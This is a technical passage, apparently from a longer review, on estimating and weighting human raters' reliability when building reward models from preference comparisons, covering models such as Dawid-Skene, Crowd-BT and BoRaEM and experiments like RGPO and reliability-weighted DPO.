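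The Prolific participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were wrong 29% of the time even though they could question an AI model, compared with 16% to 19% for the maths students. The two groups' questions differed too much for the gap to show the effect of skill.

Most comparisons of experts with crowd workers on the same items use text other than AI answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert checked 120 TikTok comments that crowd workers had labelled for hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the workers were unanimous and 71.8% of those where they were split, or 88.3% overall. An individual worker's label matched the expert's 84.6% of the time on average, so using the majority vote raised agreement by less than four points. If three such workers made independent errors, their majority would match the expert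 about 94% of the time. The workers therefore probably often disagreed with the expert on the same comments.

Crowd workers differ more clearly from trained people on harder classification tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-coding tasks from 14 papers. Crowd workers' agreement with the original human coders averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.33 for AI models, which came closer to the original coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Even 0.33 is low, so many texts must have been ambiguous, and some of the crowd's disagreement may have been reasonable.

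It is less clear that experts can provide a standard for open-ended AI answers. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 answers from AI models to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64) on how far it endorsed the user's position. A lay rater who disagrees with one of these experts about endorsement may therefore be as competent as the other expert.

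Lay raters also disagree a great deal with one another. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 Prolific workers to judge how well 900 answers supported users' ability to make their own decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. When the researchers inspected cases where workers and o3 disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers had too little domain knowledge or had spent too little time. The study did not separate these two causes, which call for different remedies.

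### A direct test

To find out whether numeracy predicts the quality of preference comparisons, researchers would have to test the same people on both. They could do so in four steps:

1. On the first day, raters take the Berlin test with the three easier questions, a short test of verbal reasoning and a survey about their education and work.
2. On another day, each rater compares 60 pairs of AI answers. In half of the pairs, one answer is better because of how it handles figures, as with the two drug answers. The other pairs contain no numbers but are about equally difficult. Several experts judge every pair independently.
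3. A week later, each rater judges 40 of the pairs again, half with numbers and half without, mixed with new pairs and with the order of the answers swapped.
4. Finally, each rater sees some of the pairs with numbers again, now with an explanation that gives the figures as counts per 1,000 people. She answers a question that checks her understanding and may then change her choice.

Testing on separate days matters because a person who is tired on one day may do badly on both the numeracy test and the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish such temporary states from a rater's lasting traits. Twenty repeats of each kind is at the top of the range that Ghafouri and colleagues give as the minimum for estimating one person's consistency. They also advise placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

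Many online raters have seen the standard test questions before. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) subtracts 0.167 points from a person's cognitive reflection score for each familiar question. Changing the names and numbers, as Malaviya and colleagues did, makes remembered answers less useful but does not stop a rater from asking a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues included their logic puzzle because GPT-4 could not solve it, which helped distinguish human participants from AI. Current models are much more capable, so researchers would do better to supervise the test.

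In the fourth step, every rater should get the explanation, whether or not her first choice matched the experts'. Otherwise, getting it would hint that she had made a mistake. The comprehension question separates people who understood and disagreed from those who did not understand, a distinction Nielsen and Rehbeck could not make.

The combined results could distinguish several explanations:

| What less numerate raters do | Likely explanation |
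|---|---|
| Contradict themselves more often, but only on pairs with numbers | They find the figures hard and partly guess |
| Contradict themselves more often on both kinds of pair | They are less careful or less able in general |
| Consistently choose differently on pairs with numbers, then switch after the explanation | They misread the figures in the same way each time |
| Consistently choose differently, understand the explanation and keep their choice | They value different things in an answer |

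The study would need about 350 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between numeracy and rating quality. It would need only about 120 if the correlation were 0.25, like the one Recchia and colleagues found, and about 780 if it were 0.10.

These figures refer to the observed correlation, which measurement noise makes smaller than the true one. Suppose raters repeat their choices 75% of the time on average, and people's true rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Twenty repeats would then measure a person's consistency with a reliability of only about 0.4. If the numeracy test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.15, and 350 raters would be enough. A true correlation of 0.15 would appear as about 0.08, and the study would need about 1,100 raters.

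Showing that numeracy matters specifically for pairs with numbers also takes more raters. The study would need about 490 to detect the difference if numeracy's observed correlation with raters' scores is 0.15 on those pairs and zero on the others, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.3. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, 490 raters judging 100 pairs each would cost at least $49,000, not counting the new pairs, the tests and the experts.

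## How can a reward model estimate each rater's reliability?

Developers rarely know their raters' numeracy scores, and few AI preference datasets contain repeated comparisons, but developers always have the ratings themselves. A rater who keeps choosing answers that other raters' choices suggest are worse is probably less reliable. But developers know which answers are worse only from the ratings, some of which come from unreliable raters. Statisticians therefore estimate the quality of the answers and the reliability of the raters together.

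### Confusion matrices, Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann model

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the correct verdicts. Their method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which lists how often she gives each verdict, depending on which verdict is correct. For a preference comparison, the entry C(first, second) is the chance that she picks the second answer when the first is better.

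The method uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current matrices to calculate, for each pair, the probability that each answer is the better one. The M-step then recalculates the matrices, counting each pair under both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose three raters judge the same pair of answers. One rater is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The first picks the full answer and the other two pick the 50% answer. If their errors are independent, the odds that the full answer is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, even though most of the raters chose the other answer.

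A matrix can also describe a rater whose accuracy depends on which answer is better. A rater who tends to click on the first answer might be right 95% of the time when the first answer is better but only 30% of the time when the second is. When she picks the first answer, the odds that it is better are only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. When she picks the second, the odds are 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1.

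*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to AI preference data. It averages the diagonal of each rater's matrix (the entries for correct verdicts) into a reliability score between 0 and 1. This score is probably unfair to raters who happen to get many ambiguous pairs, although the paper argues that it is fair to them because the method estimates the matrices jointly with the true preferences. If the two answers have equal odds of being better, the M-step counts half of the rater's verdict as right and half as wrong, whichever she picks. The score of a rater who judges mostly close pairs will therefore drift towards that of someone who guesses at random.

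A bigger limitation is that several raters have to judge each pair, or there is nothing to check a verdict against. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, avoids this by giving every item a score, as the Bradley-Terry model does. If other raters' choices put A above B and B above C, the model can check a choice between A and C that only one person made. In a reward model, the text of the answers does the linking, since similar answers get similar scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give the Crowd-BT formula, in which each rater has a number *q* between 0 and 1:

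P(A chosen over B by this rater) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A)).

With probability *q* the rater follows the scores, and otherwise she follows the same scores in reverse. A *q* of 0.5 means random choice.

The third model gives each rater their own beta in σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))). Researchers call it the Boltzmann or Boltzmann-rational model. It differs from Crowd-BT mainly on easy pairs. The two raters below are equally accurate when the score gap is 1.

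| Score gap | Crowd-BT rater, q = 0.8 | Boltzmann rater, beta = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

The Crowd-BT rater picks the worse answer a fifth of the time even when the difference is obvious, like someone who sometimes clicks without reading. The Boltzmann rater has trouble when the two answers are close in quality but gets the obvious cases right. Testing a rater on a few very easy pairs would show which description fits them better.

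Neither model accounts for a rater who prefers whichever answer comes first. FactorBT, a model from 2019, assumes that a rater sometimes follows the scores and sometimes follows features that should not matter, such as an answer's position on the screen. The developer has to list those features in advance. Position clearly belongs on the list, but length is harder to decide because some raters have good reasons to prefer a longer answer.

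### BoRaEM step by step

Shejole and colleagues fit the Boltzmann model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It works as follows:

1. Set every score to 0 and every beta to 0.8.
2. (E-step) For each comparison, multiply the rater's beta by the winner's score minus the loser's, and call the result η. Give the comparison the weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 if η is zero.
3. Hold the betas fixed and find the best scores by solving a set of linear equations.
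4. Hold the scores fixed and find each rater's beta: β = ½ Σd / (Σκd² + 1), where *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's and the sums run over her comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Shift the scores so that their average is 0, divide them by their root mean square so that their typical size is 1, and multiply the betas by the same number.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the fit hardly improves.

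The weights in step 2 make the calculation easier. No simple formula gives the best scores or betas under the logistic curve, so the algorithm replaces the logarithm of the curve with a parabola, for which steps 3 and 4 have exact solutions.

Suppose two raters each compare ten answers from chatbot A with ten from chatbot B, and each chatbot has a single score. The first rater prefers A nine times and the second prefers A six times. All the weights start at 1/4, and step 3 puts A ahead by 1.25. For the first rater, Σd is (9 − 1) × 1.25 = 10 and Σκd² is 3.9, so her beta becomes 5/4.9 = 1.02. The second rater's beta becomes 0.25, so after one pass her choices already count for much less than the first rater's.

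Because all the scores start at zero, step 3 has to update them before step 4 updates the betas. The published pseudocode updates the betas first, but the formula in step 4 would then give every rater a beta of zero, and the algorithm could never leave that point.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. This guarantee is modest because the useless solution with every score and beta at zero is also a stationary point. A second theorem says that the solution steps 3 to 5 produce is close to the best one available in that round. But it assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so that even a rater with a beta of 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time, whereas BoRaEM rescales the scores to a typical size of 1. The proof also needs more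 comparisons than the number of workers times the number of items, while assuming that no worker's comparisons form a loop (A with B, B with C, C with A). Loops are practically certain with that many random comparisons, so the case for BoRaEM rests on its experimental results rather than on these proofs.

Those results come from comparisons of faces and reading passages, not AI answers. In one dataset, 4,091 crowd workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how many pairs each method ordered correctly, based on the people's real ages and the passages' official reading levels.

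| Method | Faces | Passages | Running time, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no rater differences | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| Boltzmann model, fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 7 seconds |

Modelling the raters adds 0.2 percentage points on faces and between 1.4 and 2 on passages. The gain on faces is small partly because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the other rater models is speed.

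Estimating rater reliability helps much more when many raters are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers to the face data until they made up 44% of the total. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and its close relatives performed best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while the plain Bradley-Terry model got much worse. Deliberate wrong answers do the most damage to a pooled fit. If honest workers get a pair right 80% of the time and 44% of the pool reverses their verdicts, the pooled result is only about 54 to 46. A model with negative betas can flip the reversed verdicts and use them.

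Few developers face a pool like that, and BoRaEM can also make rankings worse. In simulations with no adversaries and as few as four comparisons per worker, the plain model ranked the items better than BoRaEM did. Four choices provide very little evidence of a person's reliability, so BoRaEM estimated hundreds of betas badly, and those errors carried over into the scores.

### Raters with only a few ratings

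The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards a common value, and does so more strongly when she has given few ratings. The "+ 1" in BoRaEM's formula for beta shrinks estimates towards zero. Take a new rater with a beta of 0.8 who has made a single comparison, between two items whose scores differ by 1. If she picked the better item, her new beta is 0.40. If she picked the worse one, it is −0.40, and the algorithm will treat her choice as evidence for the item she rejected, which is a harsh judgment to base on one comparison. If the formula pulled betas towards 0.8 instead, her new beta would be 1.05 if she picked the better item and 0.24 if she picked the worse one.

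PEBS, the method Raj uses for rating scales, pulls towards the average rater. Its formula is

estimate = ω × (the rater's own value) + (1 − ω) × (the average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters (unrelated to the penalty strength τ in reinforcement learning), and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own value. The same formula would work for betas. Suppose betas average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and score gaps are around 1. A rater's own estimate would then get a weight of about 20% after 5 comparisons, 50% after 20 and 83% after 100. If a rater's own estimate were 0.2 after 20 comparisons, the shrunken estimate would be about 0.6.

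Correcting PRISM raters' baselines and stretches reduced the typical prediction error by 7.0% without shrinkage and 8.6% with it, compared with one fit for everyone. In PluriHarms, the reduction with shrinkage was 9.7%. Shrunken estimates were worse than the common fit when a rater had given only three ratings, but better once the rater had given five. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings to match the common fit. When Raj fitted the habits on each rater's earlier ratings and predicted the later ones, the error still fell by 7.6%, so the habits last at least as long as a rater's participation in PRISM.

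Predictions got worse for 28% of raters, however. An unusual person who has given few ratings looks like an average person with noisy data, so the formula treats her as average. One alternative is to pull each rater's estimate towards the average for people with similar traits, but this works only as well as those traits predict reliability.

We can learn little about betas from these results, because they concern rating scales. Most of the gain in PRISM came from the baselines (7.5% on their own, against 0.7% for the stretch), and a baseline cancels out when a rater compares two answers. A large stretch doesn't imply a large beta either, because someone who uses the whole scale spreads out her real preferences and her random errors alike.

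### What choices leave undetermined

In the chatbot example, the first rater preferred A 90% of the time and the second 60%. Under the Boltzmann model, beta times the score gap must then be about 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for the second. If the gap is 1, those are their betas. If the gap is 2, their betas are 1.1 and 0.2, and every prediction stays the same. More data would not show which gap is right, because the choices determine only the ratio between the betas.

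*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for estimating each rater's reliability, or beta. If a rater picks the better of two items with probability *p*, then ln(p / (1 − p)) equals her beta times the gap in value between the items. A developer who shows every rater the same pair can compare their betas on one scale, and can calculate the actual values if the gap is known. In simulations with betas of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. The researchers call this accurate, but the typical error is about 0.25, a quarter of the better rater's beta.

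BoRaEM fixes the scale by convention when it sets the typical score to 1, so betas from separate datasets are not comparable. If the answers in one dataset are all close in quality, its raters will contradict one another more, and their betas will look low even if they are as careful as the raters in the other. The developer needs some raters or pairs that appear in both datasets to link the two scales.

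The direction of the scores is also undetermined, because reversing the sign of every beta and every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Normally this does no harm, since most raters tend to prefer the better item and starting with positive betas leads to the right solution. But in one set of simulations Shejole and colleagues drew the betas evenly from −1 to 1, so about half of the workers tended to pick the worse item. There is no way to tell from those choices which half is right, so BoRaEM should have ranked the items backwards about half the time. The researchers nevertheless report high accuracy. They also report that on the face data a positive starting beta and its negative give identical performance, although the negative one should reverse the ranking. Presumably their code or evaluation includes a correction for direction that is missing from the published algorithm.

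The most troublesome ambiguity is between noise and indifference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from the standard economic account of choice, in which a rater has her own value *u* for each answer, a random error disturbs each value, and she picks whichever answer comes out higher. With errors of a suitable shape and a noise scale *s*, this gives

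P(A chosen over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / s).

Suppose one rater values the full answer 2 points above the 50% answer and has a noise scale of 2, while another values it only 0.5 points higher and has a noise scale of 0.5. Both pick the full answer 73% of the time. If the model uses the same shared scores for both raters, it gives them the same low beta, even though the second has a much weaker preference and judges more precisely.

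Choice modellers, who study decisions such as how people travel to work, have argued for years about whether differences in noise can be separated from differences in taste. Some found that their models fit better when people could differ in noise as well as in tastes, and concluded that people differ a great deal in noise. Critics replied that reducing the noise in a person's choices has exactly the same effect as making all of that person's tastes proportionally stronger. They argued that the newer models fit better because they allow more flexible patterns of taste, so the improvement is not evidence about noise.

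Suppose most raters give detail twice as much weight as reassurance. A rater whose choices reflect half the usual weight on both could be noisy or indifferent, and more of her choices won't show which. A rater who weights the two equally has different tastes, because noise alone would not change the ratio. A model that assumes all raters share the same scores will treat some of that difference as unreliability.

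Noise and indifference both make raters switch answers when a comparison is repeated, so repetition alone does not separate them. Other kinds of evidence can, such as how strongly a rater said she preferred her first choice. If she picks the other answer a week later, noise is the likelier explanation if she had called her first choice "much better", but she may be indifferent if she had called it "slightly better".

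A developer who wants only the shared scores can ignore this distinction, because a rater who barely cares and a rater who guesses provide equally little information about those scores. The distinction matters if the aim is to give people what they want, since the erratic rater in the example has four times as much at stake as the indifferent one. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey describes the choice of target as the central problem. A developer could estimate the values of the average person, a subgroup or each individual, and has to choose one of these targets before a beta can be interpreted.

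One way to estimate raters' reliability is to give them a standard to follow. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) asked people to make choices according to a known reward function, so the reward gaps between options were known and only beta had to be estimated. They used four such functions with five responses each. For AI answers, a developer could plant a known number of factual errors in each answer and ask raters to pick the more accurate one. This would measure how well raters spot errors, though they may be more or less reliable when they judge by their own standards.

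### The most consistent rater is not always the most informative

A rater with a very high beta almost always picks the better answer, but her choices reveal little about how much better it is, because she would pick it whether it leads by 1 point or 5. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the answers are close, so the frequency of her errors helps show the size of the gap.

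One comparison gives Fisher information of β² × p(1 − p) about the gap between the two answers, where *p* is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. A higher β increases the first factor but reduces the second.

| Beta | Information, gap of 0.2 | Information, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
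| 5 | 4.92 | 0.17 | almost 0 |

At a gap of 1, a rater with a beta of 5 is less informative than one with a beta of 1. A rater is most informative when beta times the gap is about 2.4, so the ideal rater for any pair gets it right about 92% of the time. Close pairs should therefore go to the most reliable raters, and pairs with an obvious winner to less reliable ones.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) used this principle to choose which rater to ask in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Before each question, their method calculates which rater's answer would most improve the current estimate on average. They tested it on a simulated restaurant guide that had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. The 21 simulated raters had betas from 0 to 4. Across 100 questions, the method learned these preferences more accurately than always asking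 the rater with the highest beta or picking raters at random. It asked reliable raters first to find out which restaurants were better, then less reliable ones to find out by how much.

Freedman and colleagues extended this to raters who charge different prices and to a system that has to act while it learns. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are most relevant to her. Papers on applications are worth 8 points to her, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, so it averages 6.6 points. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, so it averages 5.6. If applications were worth only 6 points, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so even a professor who ranked them without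 mistakes could not show the program which conference is better.

The experiment is less convincing than the example. The three professors had betas of 0, 0.01 and 50. At a gap of 3 points, the professor with a beta of 0.01 would have to answer about 40,000 questions to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1 point. A professor with a beta of 0.8 would need about 20. Freedman and colleagues found that their method earned more than simpler ones that collect all their feedback first. But they let the simpler methods consult only the professor with a beta of 0.01, whose answers are almost random. That probably accounts for part of the difference.

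Cost can matter more than reliability. For example, an expert with a beta of 2 might charge $10 per comparison, while a crowd worker with a beta of 1 charges $1. At a gap of 1, the crowd worker would then provide nearly five times as much information per dollar.

All of this assumes that raters err in the way the Boltzmann model describes. The Crowd-BT rater with a *q* of 0.8 picks the better answer 77% of the time at a gap of 3 and 80% at a gap of 6, so her errors are almost no help in estimating the size of a large gap. The formula also treats errors as independent, so it overrates cheap raters who all misread percentages in the same way.

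Both methods also give each rater a single beta across all subjects. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) lets beta vary by category, such as economics or music. Its method chooses the combination of comparison and rater that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the overall region of uncertainty around the reward model's parameters. Letting beta vary means estimating many more betas. A rater with 60 comparisons spread over ten categories has only six in each, so these betas would need heavy shrinkage. The paper's main theory avoids this problem by assuming that the developer already knows the betas.

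### Overestimating beta does more harm than underestimating it

In practice a developer can only estimate beta. Ghosal and colleagues studied the effect of errors in beta with simulated people who taught a program which squares of a small grid world were valuable. When these people chose noisily, a program that assumed a beta of 1 learned much worse than one given the true value. A program that estimated beta from the calibration questions did almost as well as the one given the true value. Assuming too low a beta worsened learning only slightly.

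Overestimating a rater's beta does more harm than underestimating it, because a high beta gives her mistakes more weight. Suppose a rater with a true beta of 1 picks an answer that is really 2 points worse. Her choice counts as evidence that the two scores are the other way round, with odds of e^(2β) to 1, where β is the beta the developer has given her. If that beta is 1, the odds are about 7 to 1, and one correct choice by a similar rater cancels the error. If it is 5, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and cancelling the error takes five correct choices from raters with a beta of 1. If the developer instead gives a beta of 1 to a rater whose true beta is 5, her correct choices count for only a fifth of what they should. This wastes some good data but does not lead the developer to a wrong conclusion.

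In a language model's reward model, this applies only to differences between raters, because if every beta is too high by the same factor, the scores shrink to compensate and the predictions do not change. Ghosal and colleagues limited the possible rewards in the grid world to a fixed list, so the scores could not adjust this way.

The asymmetry is a reason to pull betas towards zero, as BoRaEM does. This keeps a newcomer who happens to get her first few comparisons right from immediately outweighing everyone else. But zero is close to the negative betas, so a competent newcomer who starts with a mistake can have her choices counted in reverse. Pulling betas towards a value somewhat below the average rater's, and allowing negative ones only after many comparisons, would guard against both errors.

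## Does weighting, screening or helping raters improve reward models?

A developer who knows how reliable each rater is can give the better raters more weight, hire only the better ones, or help the others improve. The case for weighting is clearest under ideal conditions, where every comparison has a right answer, raters make mistakes independently, and the developer knows how often each rater is right.

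### The best weights under ideal conditions

Suppose that, before anyone votes, each of two answers is equally likely to be the better one. A rater who is right with probability *p* then picks the full answer. She does this with probability *p* if the full answer is better and 1 − *p* if it is worse, so her vote multiplies the odds in its favour by *p* / (1 − *p*). Because the raters err independently, the developer can multiply the factors from all their votes, which amounts to adding the logarithms. The best possible rule therefore gives each vote the weight

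log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. The weight is 0.41 for a rater who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 for 70% and 2.20 for 90%. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so her vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

A panel might have one rater who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 79% of the time. This happens when the best rater is right and at least two of the others agree with her (0.9 × 0.82), or when she is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.48). With the optimal weights, the other four have a combined weight of 1.62 against her 2.20, so they cannot outvote her. The panel is then right 90% of the time, the same as the best rater alone, so the developer need not have paid the other four.

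Weak raters are still useful in large numbers, since the majority verdict of 51 such raters would be right about 93% of the time.

In practice, the developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy. If a rater is right 70% of the time, an estimate from a test of 20 comparisons has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Suppose five raters are all right 70% of the time, but by luck they get 17, 15, 14, 13 and 11 of the 20 test items right, which is a typical spread. The panel would be right 84% of the time with equal votes but only 78% of the time with weights based on the test scores, because the luckiest rater and any one of the next three could then outvote the rest.

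A perfect test score is an even bigger problem, because it gives the rater infinite weight. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect score on a 20-item test. Shrinking the estimates towards the average reduces both problems, as it does for betas. Even so, weighting should help only when raters differ a lot and the developer has plenty of data on each of them.

### Learning the weights along with the model

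Experiments with real workers fit this pattern. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models to classify text while estimating how reliable each worker was. They assume that a worker gives a label with probability

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K,

where K is the number of possible labels. Here β runs from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for a worker who follows the model's own probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and a worker gives one that the model considers only 10% likely. If the worker's β is 0.9, the label pulls on the model with 64% of its ordinary force. If it is 0.2, the figure is 5%, because the formula treats the label as a probable guess.

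The table shows the accuracy of a medium-sized model on test items with gold labels, when the researchers kept every worker's label.

| Task | All labels count equally | Majority vote first | Dawid-Skene first | Learned worker weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
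| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

In the first three tasks, learned weights beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points across two model sizes and two ways of collecting labels. The advantage averaged 1.6 points when each item had several labels and 4.2 points when each item had only one, so that voting was impossible. Most AI preference data has one label per comparison, so the 4.2-point figure is more relevant.

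But Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the differences between workers. For each task, they used only the workers who agreed most and least with the gold labels, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 of more than 4,000. The weights made no difference for the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality.

Their simulations are less informative. The paper describes workers who give the right answer 10% of the time as nearly random, but on a two-option question such workers are wrong far more often than someone guessing at random. This explains the most striking result, a gain of 50 points on a two-option test where ordinary training reached only 26% accuracy, well below chance. On the same test, the method estimated the β of a worker who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28, though it still ranked the workers correctly. Preference comparisons also have two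 options, so developers should trust such estimates more for ranking raters than for measuring their accuracy.

### Weighting ratings of AI answers

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* provides the most direct test on human preference data. Its method, RGPO, uses estimates of each rater's reliability to infer which answer in a pair is better, and drops the pairs it classifies as ties. It then weights each remaining pair in DPO training by how far the reliable raters agreed. Under the published formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.50.

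The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, with four ratings for each pair. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, after different kinds of training, beat a fixed GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. A language model judged which did better.

| Training data for DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, all raters equal | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
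| The same, without ratings the raters themselves doubted | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for agreement only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| RGPO (both parts) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the reliability-based labels, and the weights for agreement help only when combined with them. RGPO classifies 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the pooled labels, so it also trains on fewer contested pairs. A useful control would have dropped the same number of pairs based only on disagreement among the four raters. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain depends on knowing which raters are reliable.

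The gain on Arena-Hard is probably smaller than the 2.9 points in the table. The score varied between 44.3% and 46.6%, with no clear pattern, across six values of the setting that controls how steeply the weights rise with agreement. The default value happened to give the highest score, and the average gain across all six is 1.6 points.

Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, RGPO raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores, with a median change of +1.6 points over all 36. The largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered scores. Training Llama-3-8B on the HelpSteer2 dataset with SimPO, a relative of DPO, cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score was 26.1%, still lower than before this training.

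HelpSteer2 does not record who gave which rating, so the researchers treated the first rating of every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. Scores differ noticeably between these positions, so the positions carry some information. But each "rater" may be a mixture of several people, which makes gains on this dataset weak evidence that weighting individual raters works.

MultiPref also shows why small samples are a problem. Raters' reliability scores averaged 0.65, and the few raters who scored below 0.4 had mostly judged very few pairs, so their low scores may reflect chance more than poor judgment.

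### Weighting single comparisons

Developers can also weight individual comparisons without knowing who made them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, in the same formula that Crowd-BT uses for a rater. At a weight of 1, the algorithm treats the recorded choice as correct, at 0.5 it ignores the choice, and at 0 it reverses the choice. Every weight starts at 1, and during training the algorithm lowers it only for comparisons that the current chatbot clearly contradicts.

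A single label gives little evidence of whether it has been reversed. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate any method could achieve if half of all labels had been reversed and the true scores were known. Even the best method would misjudge whether a label had been reversed 27% of the time with a score gap of 1, and 5% of the time with a gap of 3. A rater's reliability is easier to estimate, because she may provide hundreds of labels.

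They tested the method on about 20,000 comparisons by reversing up to 30% of the labels at random and training a small chatbot on the result. A reward model then compared this chatbot's answers with those of a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, the first chatbot's answers won 34.5% of the time after ordinary DPO and 55.1% after weighted DPO. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well.

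However, the algorithm gave lower weight to only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. When a tenth of the labels were reversed, three quarters of the comparisons it down-weighted had correct labels. Weighted DPO also did slightly better than ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed (52.8% against 50%), so part of its advantage is unrelated to the added errors.

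Randomly reversed labels resemble careless mistakes. In separate simulations, Luo and colleagues instead concentrated the errors on comparisons with a particular irrelevant feature, which more closely resembles a misreading that raters share. They measured the angle between the estimated and the true preferences. With 10% of labels wrong, the angle was 16 degrees for the ordinary fit, 14 for the weighted fit and 9 for a fit to the correct labels. With 40% wrong, both the ordinary and the weighted fit were off by almost 60 degrees.

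The method uses the chatbot's current preferences to decide which ratings are suspect, so if most raters misread percentages, it would give less weight to the ratings of those who understood them.

To correct a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the ratings. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get it from a language model, which estimates the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set a separate beta for each comparison:

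β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ determines how likely bias must be to lower beta, and *k* determines how sharply beta falls. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for example, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a beta of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. Because *D* depends on the answer the rater chose, a rater who isn't fooled by a misleading question keeps her full influence. In the drug example, this method could give a choice of the 50% answer a lower beta than a choice of the full one.

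Horter and colleagues used constructed labels instead of human raters. The questions were designed to provoke biases, such as neglect of base rates, and the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. In the larger of two datasets, the original model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed beta of 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the variable beta raised it to 67.6%.

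The gap between the fixed and variable beta is so large partly because three quarters of the labels for every question were wrong, so ordinary training was bound to teach the wrong answer. When right and wrong labels were equally common, the figures were 47.9% for the fixed beta and 82.7% for the variable one.

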